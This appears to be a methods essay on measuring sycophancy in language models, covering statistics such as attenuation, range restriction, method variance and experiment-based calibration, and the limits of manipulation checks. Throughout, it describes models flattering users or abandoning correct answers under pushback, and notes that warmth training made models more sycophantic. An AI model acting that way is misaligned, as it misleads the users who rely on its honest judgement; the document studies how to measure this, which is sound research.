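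Correlations across existing models can mislead in the same way. Let $T$ be $+1$ for one style of post-training and $-1$ for another, and suppose that $T$ shifts each score by $0.5T$, through a different route for each score. This adds 0.25 to the variance of each score and to their covariance, so the correlation across all the models is 0.20 even though the scores reflect no common trait, while the correlation among models with the same style is zero.

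Model size is a plausible example of such a shared cause in benchmark data. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of publicly ranked models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. Some of the agreement between tasks therefore reflects size. But larger models may be better at reasoning, in which case the adjustment also removed real differences in ability. Similarly, comparing only models with the same post-training discards any differences in sycophancy that post-training produced.

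### Reliability and attenuation

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between cases:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the error. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring the same cases twice and correlating the results. In the example, each measure has a reliability of 0.20 among existing models and 0.80 in the experiment.

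Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls this ratio relative reliability and distinguishes it from absolute reliability, which is the size of the error itself. For instance, noise of 30 milliseconds in a reaction-time test is large if people differ by 5 milliseconds and small if they differ by 200. The error variance is easy to recover from the total variance of the scores:

$$\sigma_E^2 = (1 - \rho)\,\sigma_{\text{total}}^2.$$

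The error variance is $0.80 \times 1.25 = 1$ for the existing models and $0.20 \times 5 = 1$ for the experiment. Researchers should compare error variances to find out whether a questionnaire is more precise in one setting than in the other, because reliabilities also change with the spread of the trait.

Unreliable measures weaken, or attenuate, the correlations between them. If the errors are independent,

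$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_B\,\rho_S}.$$

As Lin points out, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate above about 0.63 with a perfectly reliable measure of behaviour. Charles Spearman's correction for attenuation, published in 1904, adjusts for unreliability by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. In the example, the corrected correlation is $0.20/0.20 = 1$ for existing models and $0.80/0.80 = 1$ for the experiment, so both sources of variance lead to the correct conclusion that the measures capture the same $\theta$.

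The correction also gives a correlation of 1 when an instruction moves each score separately and there is no trait. A second measurement under the same instruction reproduces the instruction's effect, so the correction counts that effect as a true difference. Because it removes only noise, it can't show whether a trait or an instruction caused the remaining correlation.

Correcting a correlation for unreliability is also unstable in small or noisy samples. In one simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% exceeded 1, the maximum possible for a correlation. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found the same problem with two scores for how hard each training image is for an image classifier. They corrected the correlation between the scores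 separately for 100 classes of images and got absolute values above 1 for 70 of them. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number that small can greatly inflate the result.

Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation for unreliability only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. This more than halved the mean squared error in simulations with 500 cases. Studies that compare language models rarely include close to 500 models.

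Reducing the noise is safer than correcting for it. If a researcher averages $K$ repetitions of a measure whose single-run reliability is $\rho_1$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}.$$

If $\rho_1 = 0.20$, sixteen independent repetitions of each measure ($K = 16$), which are easy to run on language models, would raise the correlation among existing models to 0.80. This is as large an increase as the strong instructions produced, but it doesn't require changing any model's sycophancy.

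However, averaging only removes errors that change from one repetition to the next. If a model misreads a questionnaire item the same way every time, the mistake remains in the average. Errors that two measures share can also make their correlation too high. When Li and Ni computed both difficulty scores from the same training run, the errors in the two scores correlated at 0.28. Dividing by the reliabilities doesn't remove this inflation, so they correlated scores from different runs. The equivalent precaution for self-report and behaviour is to collect them in separate conversations.

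### Range restriction

A low correlation among existing models may also result from range restriction, which occurs when the cases in a study vary less than the population of interest. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt's complaint about people who judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the students who were admitted. An examination could separate strong applicants from weak ones very well and still predict little among those who passed. Similarly, if developers retrain their most sycophantic models before release, the released models may be too alike for a questionnaire to rank well.

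Robert Thorndike's standard correction applies when selection took place on one of the two measured variables:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + (u^2 - 1)\,r^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the restricted group and $u$ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the selected variable in the full population, divided by its standard deviation in the restricted group. As *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* explains, the correction assumes a straight-line relation between the variables and equal scatter around the line. The line and the scatter also have to be the same in both groups.

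They are not the same in the sycophancy example. The variance of self-reports is 1.25 among existing models and 5 in the experiment, so $u$ is 2 and the corrected correlation is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.20}{\sqrt{1 + 3 \times 0.04}} \approx 0.38.$$

The corrected correlation is closer to the experiment's 0.80 than the uncorrected one, but still far too low. The formula would be right if someone had selected the models by their self-report scores. Here the two groups differ in $\theta$, which changes how well one score predicts the other. A one-point difference in self-report predicts a difference in behaviour of 0.20 points among existing models and 0.80 points in the experiment.

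It is also unclear what the full population would be. A university knows who applied, but no corresponding population of models has a sycophancy variance of 4. The correlation of 0.80 applies to the range the experimenter chose. If the aim is to rank the models people use, the restricted correlation is the relevant one, and better measurement will help more than correcting the correlation.

### Method variance

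The simple model leaves out method variance, which is easy to add. Let each self-report equal the trait, plus a stable tendency of the model to give high or low self-ratings, plus noise. Let each behavioural score have a similar method effect of its own, unrelated to the first. Finally, add caution as a second trait, unrelated to sycophancy but equally variable. With $\sigma_M^2$ for the method variance, the three kinds of correlation are

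$$r_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_M^2}{V}, \qquad r_{\text{same trait}} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{V}, \qquad r_{\text{same method}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{V},$$

where $V = \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_E^2$. If the method variance and the error variance are both 1, the correlations are as follows:

| | Existing models (trait variance 0.25) | Strong induction of both traits (trait variance 4) |
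|---|---|---|
| Same measure, repeated | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Among existing models, self-reported sycophancy correlates four times as strongly with self-reported caution as with sycophantic behaviour, so the questionnaire fails the strictest of Campbell and Fiske's comparisons. In the experiment, it passes easily if the experimenter varies the two traits independently. This shows that the questionnaire can detect large changes in sycophancy, but it is only weak evidence that the questionnaire can rank existing models.

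Correcting for attenuation doesn't solve this problem either. Method effects recur whenever someone repeats the measure, so they count as reliable variance. For existing models, the corrected correlation between the two measures of sycophancy is $0.11/0.56 = 0.20$, although both measure the same underlying trait.

Method effects of this kind are large in real benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a label exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they reduced the formats to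 two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526, and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

### Strong effects that rank cases poorly

A measure can respond strongly to an experimental manipulation and still be useless for ranking cases. Bach (2023), in *Psychometrics in experimental psychology*, shows this with simulated experiments on fear learning, in which people learn that a signal such as a tone predicts an electric shock. Each simulation had 100 people who all learned exactly the same amount.

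In the first example, the measure is how strongly people startle at a loud noise. Apart from learning, only a small random error affects it, so the startle response clearly increases in everyone. But when the same people go through a second experiment, the correlation between their two increases is 0.01, because everyone learned the same amount and the differences between people are only random error.

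The second example uses skin conductance, a measure of sweating. People differ consistently in how much they sweat for the same amount of learning. The average effect is less clear than for startle, but the reliability is much higher. Someone who chose the more reliable measure would therefore pick skin conductance, which is worse at detecting learning.

Bach then adds a measure based on heart rate, whose stable differences between people are unrelated to those in skin conductance. Each measure is reliable and responds to learning, yet the correlation between them is close to zero. A researcher might conclude that they measure two different kinds of learning, although the simulation contains only one.

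The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose a researcher takes 25 models and changes the sycophancy of each from 2 points below its usual level to 2 points above. In the simple model, the behavioural and self-report measures each rise by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so nearly every model's scores rise. But the changes in the two measures have an expected correlation of zero across models, because the true change is the same for every model. If the models' usual levels have a variance of 0.25, the expected correlation between the scores themselves is 0.81 across both conditions and 0.20 within each condition. A published correlation from such an experiment is hard to interpret unless the researcher explains which of these three correlations it is. Bach proposes judging measures by their retrodictive validity, the correlation between scores and the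 trait levels that the experiment was meant to produce.

Experiments on people show the same pattern. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students on seven well-established tasks and retested them about three weeks later. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and respond more slowly when the word spells a different colour. Every attempt to reproduce this effect succeeded in a replication project that Hedge and colleagues cite, but its retest reliability was only 0.60 in one sample and 0.66 in another. In a similar task with arrows, the reliabilities were 0.40 and 0.57. The tendency to see a large shape before the small ones that make it up was highly robust, but its reliability was zero. Questionnaires about impulsivity, which psychologists had designed to distinguish between people, had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91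 in the same samples.

This is partly because these tasks use difference scores. In the first sample, reaction times in the arrow task had a reliability of 0.74 in the easy condition and 0.66 in the hard condition, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. Subtracting one reaction time from the other removes each person's general speed, which accounts for much of the stable variation between people, but leaves the noise. An analogous score for a language model would be how much more often it gives in under pressure than without it.

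The paradox is only apparent because, as Krajcsi explains, reliability depends on the ratio of true differences between people to noise, whereas the power to detect an average effect depends on their sum. Large true differences therefore raise reliability but make an average effect harder to detect. As a result, psychologists who keep the tasks that most dependably show an average effect tend to keep tasks on which people differ little.

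*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability is just as relevant to comparisons between groups as it is to correlations. Noise widens the spread of scores within each group, which makes a given difference between the groups smaller relative to that spread. Suppose that two developers' models differ in average sycophancy by one standard deviation of the true trait. At a reliability of 0.20, the difference is only $\sqrt{0.20} \approx 0.45$ standard deviations of the observed scores.

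### What a small number of models can show

Estimates from existing models are also imprecise because there are few models to compare. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to transform the correlation into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ for $N$ independent cases. For a correlation of 0.20 among 25 models, the approximate 95% confidence interval is −0.21 to 0.55. The result is compatible with a weak negative relation, no relation or a fairly strong positive one. For 0.80 among 25 models, the interval is 0.59 to 0.91.

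The same transformation shows how many models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation:

$$N \approx \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z}\right)^2 + 3.$$

This comes to about 85 models for a correlation of 0.3, and about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. These are correlations between observed scores, so for true correlations of the same size, noisy measures increase the number of models needed. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a true correlation of 0.3 requires 133 cases if both measures have a reliability of 0.8, and 304 if the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.7.

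Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how a small sample misled them. They compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents. One tests whether a model recognises harmless records of agents' actions as harmless, and the other tests whether it avoids carrying out harmful tasks. The rank correlation between the two was −0.64 among the first seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18 models. In a quarter of random sets of seven models drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

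Even the estimate from 18 models was unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 when Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, and uses fifteen. It estimates that a rank correlation among fifteen models has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Fifteen models are therefore enough to distinguish strong agreement from none, but not a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.5.

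These calculations assume that the models are independent, and models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Suppose each developer contributes $k$ models, and that two models from the same developer correlate at $a$ on one measure and at $b$ on the other. If the measures are otherwise unrelated, the effective number of models is roughly

$$N_{\text{effective}} \approx \frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\,ab}.$$

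Twenty-five models from five developers, with $a$ and $b$ both 0.7, provide only about as much information as eight independent models. Desai and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models, using the 31 families formed by their 53 models.

Repeated measurement can partly compensate for a shortage of models. In the simple statistical model, 16 repetitions raise the expected correlation from 0.20 to 0.80, which reduces the number of independent language models needed from about 194 to about 10. This works only to the extent that the errors average out, and more repetitions can't remove a confounder such as post-training style.

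An experimenter who manipulates the variance can easily collect thousands of conversations, but they may contain very few independent manipulations. A thousand conversations under two instructions can give a precise estimate of what those two instructions do. The experimenter has to try many different instructions to learn whether the result holds for instructions in general.

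## What an experiment on the trait can validate

An experimenter who manipulates a trait can predict in advance which cases should score high and which should score low. If the experimenter tells half the copies of a model to flatter and the other half to be blunt, the better a measure of sycophancy is, the more cleanly it should separate the two halves. In *Calibrating the experimental measurement of psychological attributes*, Bach, Melinscak and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a method for comparing measures, called experiment-based calibration.

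Calibration experiments take their name from the physical sciences, where calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a trusted reference. The reference for the kilogram used to be a block of metal in Paris. Since 2019, the references for all seven base units have been experiments whose outcomes physical theory prescribes (Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt, 2025, *Calibration experiments*). Psychology has no physical reference for anxiety or sycophancy, but it has experiments that change them in a predictable direction. The researcher writes down the trait level that each condition should produce, runs the experiment, and measures the trait in several ways. They then compare the measures by their retrodictive validity, which is each measure's correlation with the intended levels.

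### Intended, true and measured levels

Let $I$ be the level of sycophancy that the experimenter intends in a given conversation, $\theta$ the level that the model actually reaches, and $Y$ its score on some measure. Leaving out constants,

$$\theta = \gamma I + \omega, \qquad Y = \beta\theta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the slopes of the best-fitting straight lines. The term $\omega$ is the part of the true level that the intended level doesn't predict, because the instruction works better in some conversations than in others. Bach and colleagues call it experimental aberration. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error of the measure. The residuals of a best-fitting line never correlate with its predictor, so $\omega$ is automatically uncorrelated with $I$, and $\varepsilon$ with $\theta$.

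The method needs one real assumption, which is that $\omega$ and $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated with each other. Since $\gamma I = \theta - \omega$, the measurement error is then uncorrelated with the intended level too, and

$$\operatorname{cov}(I, Y) = \beta \operatorname{cov}(I, \theta) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\theta, Y)\,\operatorname{cov}(I, \theta)}{\sigma_\theta^2}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviations of $I$ and $Y$ gives

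$$\operatorname{corr}(I, Y) = \operatorname{corr}(I, \theta) \times \operatorname{corr}(\theta, Y).$$

The correlation between intended and true levels describes how well the experiment worked, and it is the same for every measure taken in that experiment. The correlation between true and measured levels is the accuracy of the measure, which the researcher wants to know but can't observe. Measures from the same experiment can therefore differ in retrodictive validity only if they differ in accuracy.

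Suppose the instructions produce true levels that correlate at 0.8 with the intended ones. Suppose also that a count of how often the model gives in to pushback has an accuracy of 0.9, and a questionnaire has an accuracy of 0.5. Their retrodictive validities are $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, so the experiment ranks the two measures correctly.

### Why the coefficients only rank measures

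The figure of 0.72 is not the accuracy of the behavioural measure, and it would change if the experimenter wrote weaker instructions:

| | Strong instructions (intended–true correlation 0.8) | Weak instructions (intended–true correlation 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (accuracy 0.9) | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Questionnaire (accuracy 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The behavioural measure scores higher in both columns. But a reader who took the questionnaire's 0.40 from one paper and the behavioural measure's 0.36 from another would conclude that the questionnaire is better. Bach therefore advises comparing measures only within the same experimental procedure, and ideally within the same experiment. Mancinelli and Bach (2026), in *Experiment-based calibration*, add that a coefficient means little on its own, and that coefficients may differ between two experiments that rank the measures identically. They combine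 experiments using Bayes factors, which express how strongly the data favour one measure over another, rather than by averaging the coefficients.

A researcher can still learn a little more than a ranking from the numbers. Suppose the researcher has seen only the 0.72 and the 0.40, and sampling error is negligible. No correlation exceeds 1, so the questionnaire's accuracy must be at least 0.40. For the same reason, the correlation between intended and true levels must be at least 0.72, so the questionnaire's accuracy can be at most $0.40/0.72 \approx 0.56$. Bach and colleagues suggest using an exceptionally accurate measure this way to set an upper limit on the accuracy of the others.

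A weak manipulation still ranks measures correctly as long as intended and true levels correlate positively, but it requires larger samples because smaller coefficients are harder to tell apart. Published retrodictive validities are often modest. For human fear learning, *Experiment-based calibration in psychology* (Bach, 2023) reports values from about 0.20 for some ways of analysing skin conductance to 0.51 for the startle response. Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt describe one such experiment in which three of five bodily measures had values close to zero, while startle reached 0.46 and pupil dilation 0.60.

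A calibration experiment can show which of two agreeing measures is better, which a multitrait-multimethod matrix can't do. Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt simulated two ways of asking people how confident they are in an answer. The two measures correlated at 0.877 with each other and hardly at all with a measure of political extremism, so both would pass a check based on the matrix. But one had a more distorted relation to true confidence, and its retrodictive validity in a simulated calibration experiment was 0.270, against 0.473 for the other. Choosing by reliability would, if anything, have favored the more distorted measure, which had a reliability of 0.999, against 0.958 for the better one.

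A "measure" here includes the method for turning raw data into a score. Psychologists have used calibration to choose between settings for filtering the same recording. Researchers could use it to compare probes at different layers of a language model, or different ways of averaging a probe's output over a reply. The best of forty probes will rank first partly by luck, so researchers would need to confirm its performance in new conversations.

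### A manipulation already known to work

Calibration assumes that the manipulation works. Bach's instructions begin with choosing a procedure that "uncontroversially affects" the target variable and doesn't affect others, so an experiment designed to find out whether a treatment works is unsuitable. Published experiments that tested some other hypothesis are also unsuitable, because journals favour clear results, which makes published effects too large on average.

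Researchers can agree on how to change a variable without agreeing on how to measure it, or even on what it is. For example, they disagree about the nature of the association that people form between a tone and a shock, but decades of work have left little doubt that pairing the two produces an association, and a collaboration of 25 laboratories has agreed on a standard experiment. Agreement is even easier in research on perception, because making an object physically brighter makes it look brighter.

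Sycophancy research has nothing comparable yet. The experts whom Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic, so they would presumably also disagree about which instructions "uncontroversially" produce sycophancy. An instruction to abandon correct answers whenever a user objects comes close for that one behaviour. Researchers could use it to calibrate measures of giving in, but it would be a poor standard for measures of flattery.

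Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt exclude stable traits from calibration because experimenters can't change them. In language models, further training can change lasting tendencies, but an instruction acts only while it remains in the conversation. The instruction may put the model into a temporary state without changing the lasting tendency, in which case the experiment calibrates measures of the state.

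### When calibration favours the wrong measure

Bach and colleagues give an example that violates the assumption that aberration and measurement error are uncorrelated. Researchers want to test a new measure of how pleasant people find pictures, and they use an earlier group's ratings of the same pictures as the intended levels. Suppose that people's ratings distort their real feelings in a consistent way, for instance by exaggerating differences in the middle of the scale. The intended levels then contain that distortion, and so do the ratings of new participants. The new participants' ratings match the intended levels almost perfectly because both come from the same rating scale, and a new measure without any distortion looks worse.

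Bach and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with only two levels at a time. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the shared distortion disappears, and in the example the two measures then do equally well. This works for a distorted scale but doesn't help if the manipulation affects one of the measures directly, which is the greater danger with prompts.

Bach published a more general result in 2025. According to the University of Bonn's *New Article on Experiment-Based Calibration in Psychology Published* (2025), if competing measures reflect different latent variables, calibration will favour those that reflect the variable most closely related to the manipulation. This may not be the variable the researcher intended to measure.

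Suppose a model is told to "be agreeable" and then given a questionnaire with items such as "I am an agreeable assistant". The instruction most directly changes how the model describes itself, which is also what the questionnaire measures. In the extreme case, the answers restate the instruction. They then correlate at 1 with the intended levels, but their correlation with true sycophancy can be no higher than the instruction's own, which was 0.8 in the earlier example. The count of how often the model gives in is a better measure of sycophancy, with an accuracy of 0.9, but its retrodictive validity is only 0.72, so a researcher using calibration would choose the questionnaire.

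The product formula gives $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ for the questionnaire, but the actual value is 1 because the questionnaire's errors are no longer independent of the aberration. When the instruction fails to produce the intended level of sycophancy, the questionnaire score still matches the intended level. Researchers can't detect this in the data because nobody observes the true levels.

Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt think that a treatment and a measure are less likely to share method effects than two measures are, because they usually rely on quite different procedures. That seems right when the treatment is an electric shock and the measure is pupil size. With a prompted language model, however, the treatment and the questionnaire are both English sentences in the same conversation, and they may share words.

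When a manipulation may have side effects, they suggest a negative control, a second experiment that changes the suspected confound and leaves the trait alone. In their example, the suspected confound is the pressure to appear modest when a decision is difficult. An experimenter could have people rate their confidence in front of several researchers or alone in a room, and scores on a measure of confidence should barely change. For sycophancy, an experimenter could instruct a model to describe itself as agreeable if anyone asks, but to treat users' claims exactly as before. If this instruction changes questionnaire scores as much as "be agreeable" does, the questionnaire is probably measuring self-description. The instruction might change how the model treats users after all, so the experimenter has to check that it doesn't.

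Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt also argue that calibration makes a separate test of discriminant validity unnecessary, because irrelevant variance lowers a measure's correlation with the intended levels. The argument holds only for influences that vary within the experiment independently of the treatment. Bach and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that their criterion guarantees sensitivity but not specificity. For example, skin conductance responds to fear memory and to many other things, which an experimenter can hold constant during calibration. If they vary in a later study, the scores become ambiguous again. Similarly, a probe that responds to both sycophancy and politeness could do well in an experiment where politeness stays constant, and then rank existing models partly by how polite they are.

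### What a manipulation check shows

If calibration requires a manipulation that works, a researcher must first find out whether a new sycophancy prompt works. Psychologists usually use a manipulation check, which measures whether a treatment changed the state it was meant to change. After showing a frightening film, for example, they ask participants how frightened they are. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) cites a survey in which more than 75% of social psychologists considered such a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment.

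A manipulation check can reveal that a treatment failed. If a model rates its eagerness to please at 2 out of 5 both with and without the instruction, either the instruction did nothing or the rating is insensitive, and the experiment isn't ready. A successful check shows that the instruction changed something the rating responds to.

A successful manipulation check doesn't show that the change in the rating caused the change in behaviour, because an instruction could affect each through a separate pathway and still pass the check. In *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) repeat Sigall and Mills's (1998) argument that manipulation checks don't allow researchers to accept or rule out alternative explanations of a causal effect. They consider checks harmful outside special cases such as pilot testing, because a successful check makes researchers more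 confident than the evidence warrants.

Some researchers try to strengthen the evidence from a check by showing statistically that it mediates the effect, meaning that the treatment predicts the check scores and the check scores predict the outcome. Hauser and colleagues object that the second relation is only a correlation, even in a randomised experiment, because the experimenter randomly assigned the treatment but not the check scores.

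A series of experiments by Stanley Schachter illustrates the difference. Schachter tried to make participants anxious by telling them to expect electric shocks, then asked whether they wanted to wait alone or with others. In some follow-up experiments the threat didn't reliably raise anxiety, so he regrouped the participants by how anxious they said they were. The relation between anxiety and wanting company, which had not been significant between the original groups, became significant. But the participants in the new groups had sorted themselves, so they could also have differed in other ways. Schachter had replaced manipulated variance with naturally occurring variance. A researcher who discards all the conversations in which a sycophancy prompt failed to make the model sycophantic does the same thing.

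### Checks that change what comes next

Asking about a state can also change it, so a check can cancel an effect or produce one. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment in which sadness made people less satisfied with life in general unless they had first described their feelings, perhaps because this led them to attribute the sadness to its real source. In other experiments, an easy or difficult memory task affected later judgements only if participants rated the task's difficulty before making them.

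A dispute about replication shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. In the original study, people found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile. A large replication found no such effect, but its organisers had added a video camera to check that participants held the pen correctly. When another team ran the experiment both ways, the effect appeared only without the camera. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, so the dispute continued.

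A manipulation check at the end of the experiment can't affect the outcome, but the check itself may be less accurate. Someone who has just punished an opponent may no longer feel angry, or may conclude that they must have been angry because they punished the opponent. Hauser and colleagues prefer to test the manipulation in a separate pilot study, or to use measures that participants don't notice. Otherwise, they say, the only way to find out whether a check affects the results is to run the experiment with and without it. Few researchers do this. Of 614 empirical papers from 2015 and early 2016, 204 included a manipulation check, and 180 of those used a verbal check that always came at the same point.

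In a conversation with a language model, a check creates the same risk of carry-over as a questionnaire that comes before a behavioural task.

### How often psychologists validate their manipulations

In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko (2020) examined how experimenters justified 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in the field. Experimenters had created the vast majority for a single study, without validating them beforehand. Roughly 42% had no evidence of validity, according to VCU News' *An untested foundation?*, so readers had to rely on whether the procedure looked right. Only 9% had both a pilot test or manipulation check and a citation for the validation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological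 Science*.

Where there was a check, it was usually a single question whose purpose was plain to participants. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* adds that such a question can fail entirely to measure the intended state. If an experimenter asks people to remember a time when they lacked control and then asks how much control they had, the answers may show only that they remembered the right sort of event, not that they feel any loss of control now. It is easy to make the same error with language models. If a model is instructed to "be agreeable" and then reports being agreeable, its report shows that it can read the instruction, not that it has become more agreeable.

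According to Chester, the audit shows that the validity of the manipulations is unknown, not that they are invalid. It also covers only one journal and one year. Still, researchers who borrow methods from social psychology to study language models shouldn't assume that there was good evidence for the validity of the originals.

*Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* recommends validating a manipulation with validated checks before using it, then keeping the procedure standard. It also recommends estimating the size and duration of the effect, and what the manipulation does to several related constructs. That last recommendation overlaps with *Making inferential leaps* (2022), which rejects manipulation checks as "at best uninformative" and offers four alternatives: assess how specific the manipulation is, test predictions that would be surprising if the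 theory were false, try to cast doubt on rival explanations, and weigh the explanations against each other. For sycophancy, a surprising prediction might be that a prompt that makes a model praise bad poems also makes it abandon correct arithmetic.

Rejecting manipulation checks seems too sweeping for calibration. The argument against them applies to an experimenter who wants to explain an effect and gains little from learning that the treatment moved a related measure. Calibration assumes that the manipulation moves the trait, so a pilot study that supports this assumption is useful, as even Fayant and colleagues allow.

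### When the check is one of the measures under test

A manipulation check is itself a measure of the trait, so the validation can become circular. Suppose a researcher wants to validate a sycophancy questionnaire and uses the same questionnaire to confirm that the instructions work. The same change in scores is then taken as evidence both that the instructions work and that the questionnaire is valid. A questionnaire whose items merely repeat the instructions would pass both tests.

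The circularity can be harder to see. A researcher might write 50 instructions, keep the five that raise questionnaire scores most, and use them to compare the questionnaire with a behavioural measure and a probe. Some instructions will have raised the scores by making the model more sycophantic, and others by changing only how it describes itself. Selecting on questionnaire scores keeps both kinds, which gives the questionnaire an advantage in the comparison unrelated to its accuracy.

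An independent check avoids the circularity because it can show that the instructions did not change the trait. For example, people could rate the model's feedback on mediocre business plans without knowing which instruction the model had received. If the instructions change only how the model describes itself, these ratings will stay the same. The ratings must not be among the measures being compared, and they should share as little method with those measures as possible. A probe fitted to labels of whether the model gave in would not be an independent check on a count of how often it gave in.

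The human ratings need validating too, but they have to meet a much lower standard, which avoids a regress. Calibration needs only a positive correlation between intended and true levels, so a crude check that the instructions work roughly as intended is enough to support a comparison between much finer measures. What counts as sycophantic feedback still depends on somebody's idea of sycophancy, which may have to change. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, regard such revision as normal in successful sciences and give memory as one example from psychology. Early researchers treated memory as a single thing, and later researchers divided it into several kinds because of new experiments.

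Even a good independent check leaves a gap. It can show that the instructions changed sycophancy, but not that they left everything else alone.

### Fat-handed interventions

The philosopher Markus Eronen argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020) that this gap is normal in psychology. Like Weinberger's objection to Borsboom, his argument relies on a theory that defines causes by what interventions on them would change. To show that $X$ causes $Y$, a researcher must intervene on $X$ while other variables stay fixed, and the intervention must not affect $Y$ except through $X$. A drug trial meets this condition if the pill contains nothing besides the drug that helps patients recover.

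Psychological interventions usually don't meet this requirement, for two reasons that Eronen and Bringmann set out. First, experimenters can't change a thought or feeling directly. They use instructions, films or tasks, which are too imprecise to change only one psychological variable. It is hardly possible, for example, to make people feel a loss of control without also affecting their motivation, attention or anxiety. Interventions that affect other variables in this way are called "fat-handed". Second, experimenters can't measure psychological variables directly, so it is hard to find out what else an intervention changed. Eronen adds that such interventions are also "soft", meaning that they push a variable in some direction without fixing its value.

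Eronen and Bringmann's main example is research on ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people who have resisted a plate of cookies give up sooner on a difficult puzzle. Resisting cookies might use up self-control, but it might also make people annoyed or less motivated, and any of these could explain the result. After hundreds of studies had seemed to support the theory, a replication across many laboratories found an effect close to zero (0.04 standard deviations). Another study tested one of the most popular depletion tasks, crossing out letters according to complicated rules, and found no evidence that it affected self-control.

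As Eronen and Bringmann acknowledge, the argument doesn't apply to claims about the external treatment. If a researcher assigns prompts at random and the "be agreeable" prompt doubles the rate of giving in, then the prompt caused the increase, regardless of the intermediate steps. The difficulty arises when the researcher also claims that the prompt worked by raising sycophancy.

A side effect of the prompt spoils a calibration experiment only if it influences some of the measures being compared. If the prompt also makes replies longer, but length affects none of the measures, the extra length does no harm. If the prompt makes the model warmer and a probe responds to warmth, that response will be mistaken for detection of sycophancy.

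### Whether language models are easier to intervene on

Eronen's argument is about human minds, and three of its premises look weaker for language models because researchers can replay a conversation exactly, copy a model as often as they like, and read or change its activations.

Replaying a conversation with a model helps most with holding other variables fixed. In experiments on people, random assignment does this only on average across a group, so researchers can't tell from a drug trial what the drug did for any one patient. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can replay one conversation with a single sentence changed and attribute any systematic difference to that sentence, for that model in that conversation. They need repeated runs if the model picks its words partly at random, and a company may alter a model that it hosts. The replay holds everything outside the changed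 sentence fixed, but that sentence may still change the model's warmth, caution and sycophancy all at once.

A researcher can copy a conversation just after the instruction, then give the manipulation check to one copy and the behavioural task to another, so that neither affects responses to the other. Hauser and colleagues couldn't do this with their human participants. Copies also make it easy to look for side effects, because fifty copies can each answer questions about a different trait, whereas fifty questionnaires would exhaust a person and probably change their mood.

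Training copies of one model differently removes differences in their background, but the training can still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes traits other than the one it targets. For example, training for warmth also made models more sycophantic.

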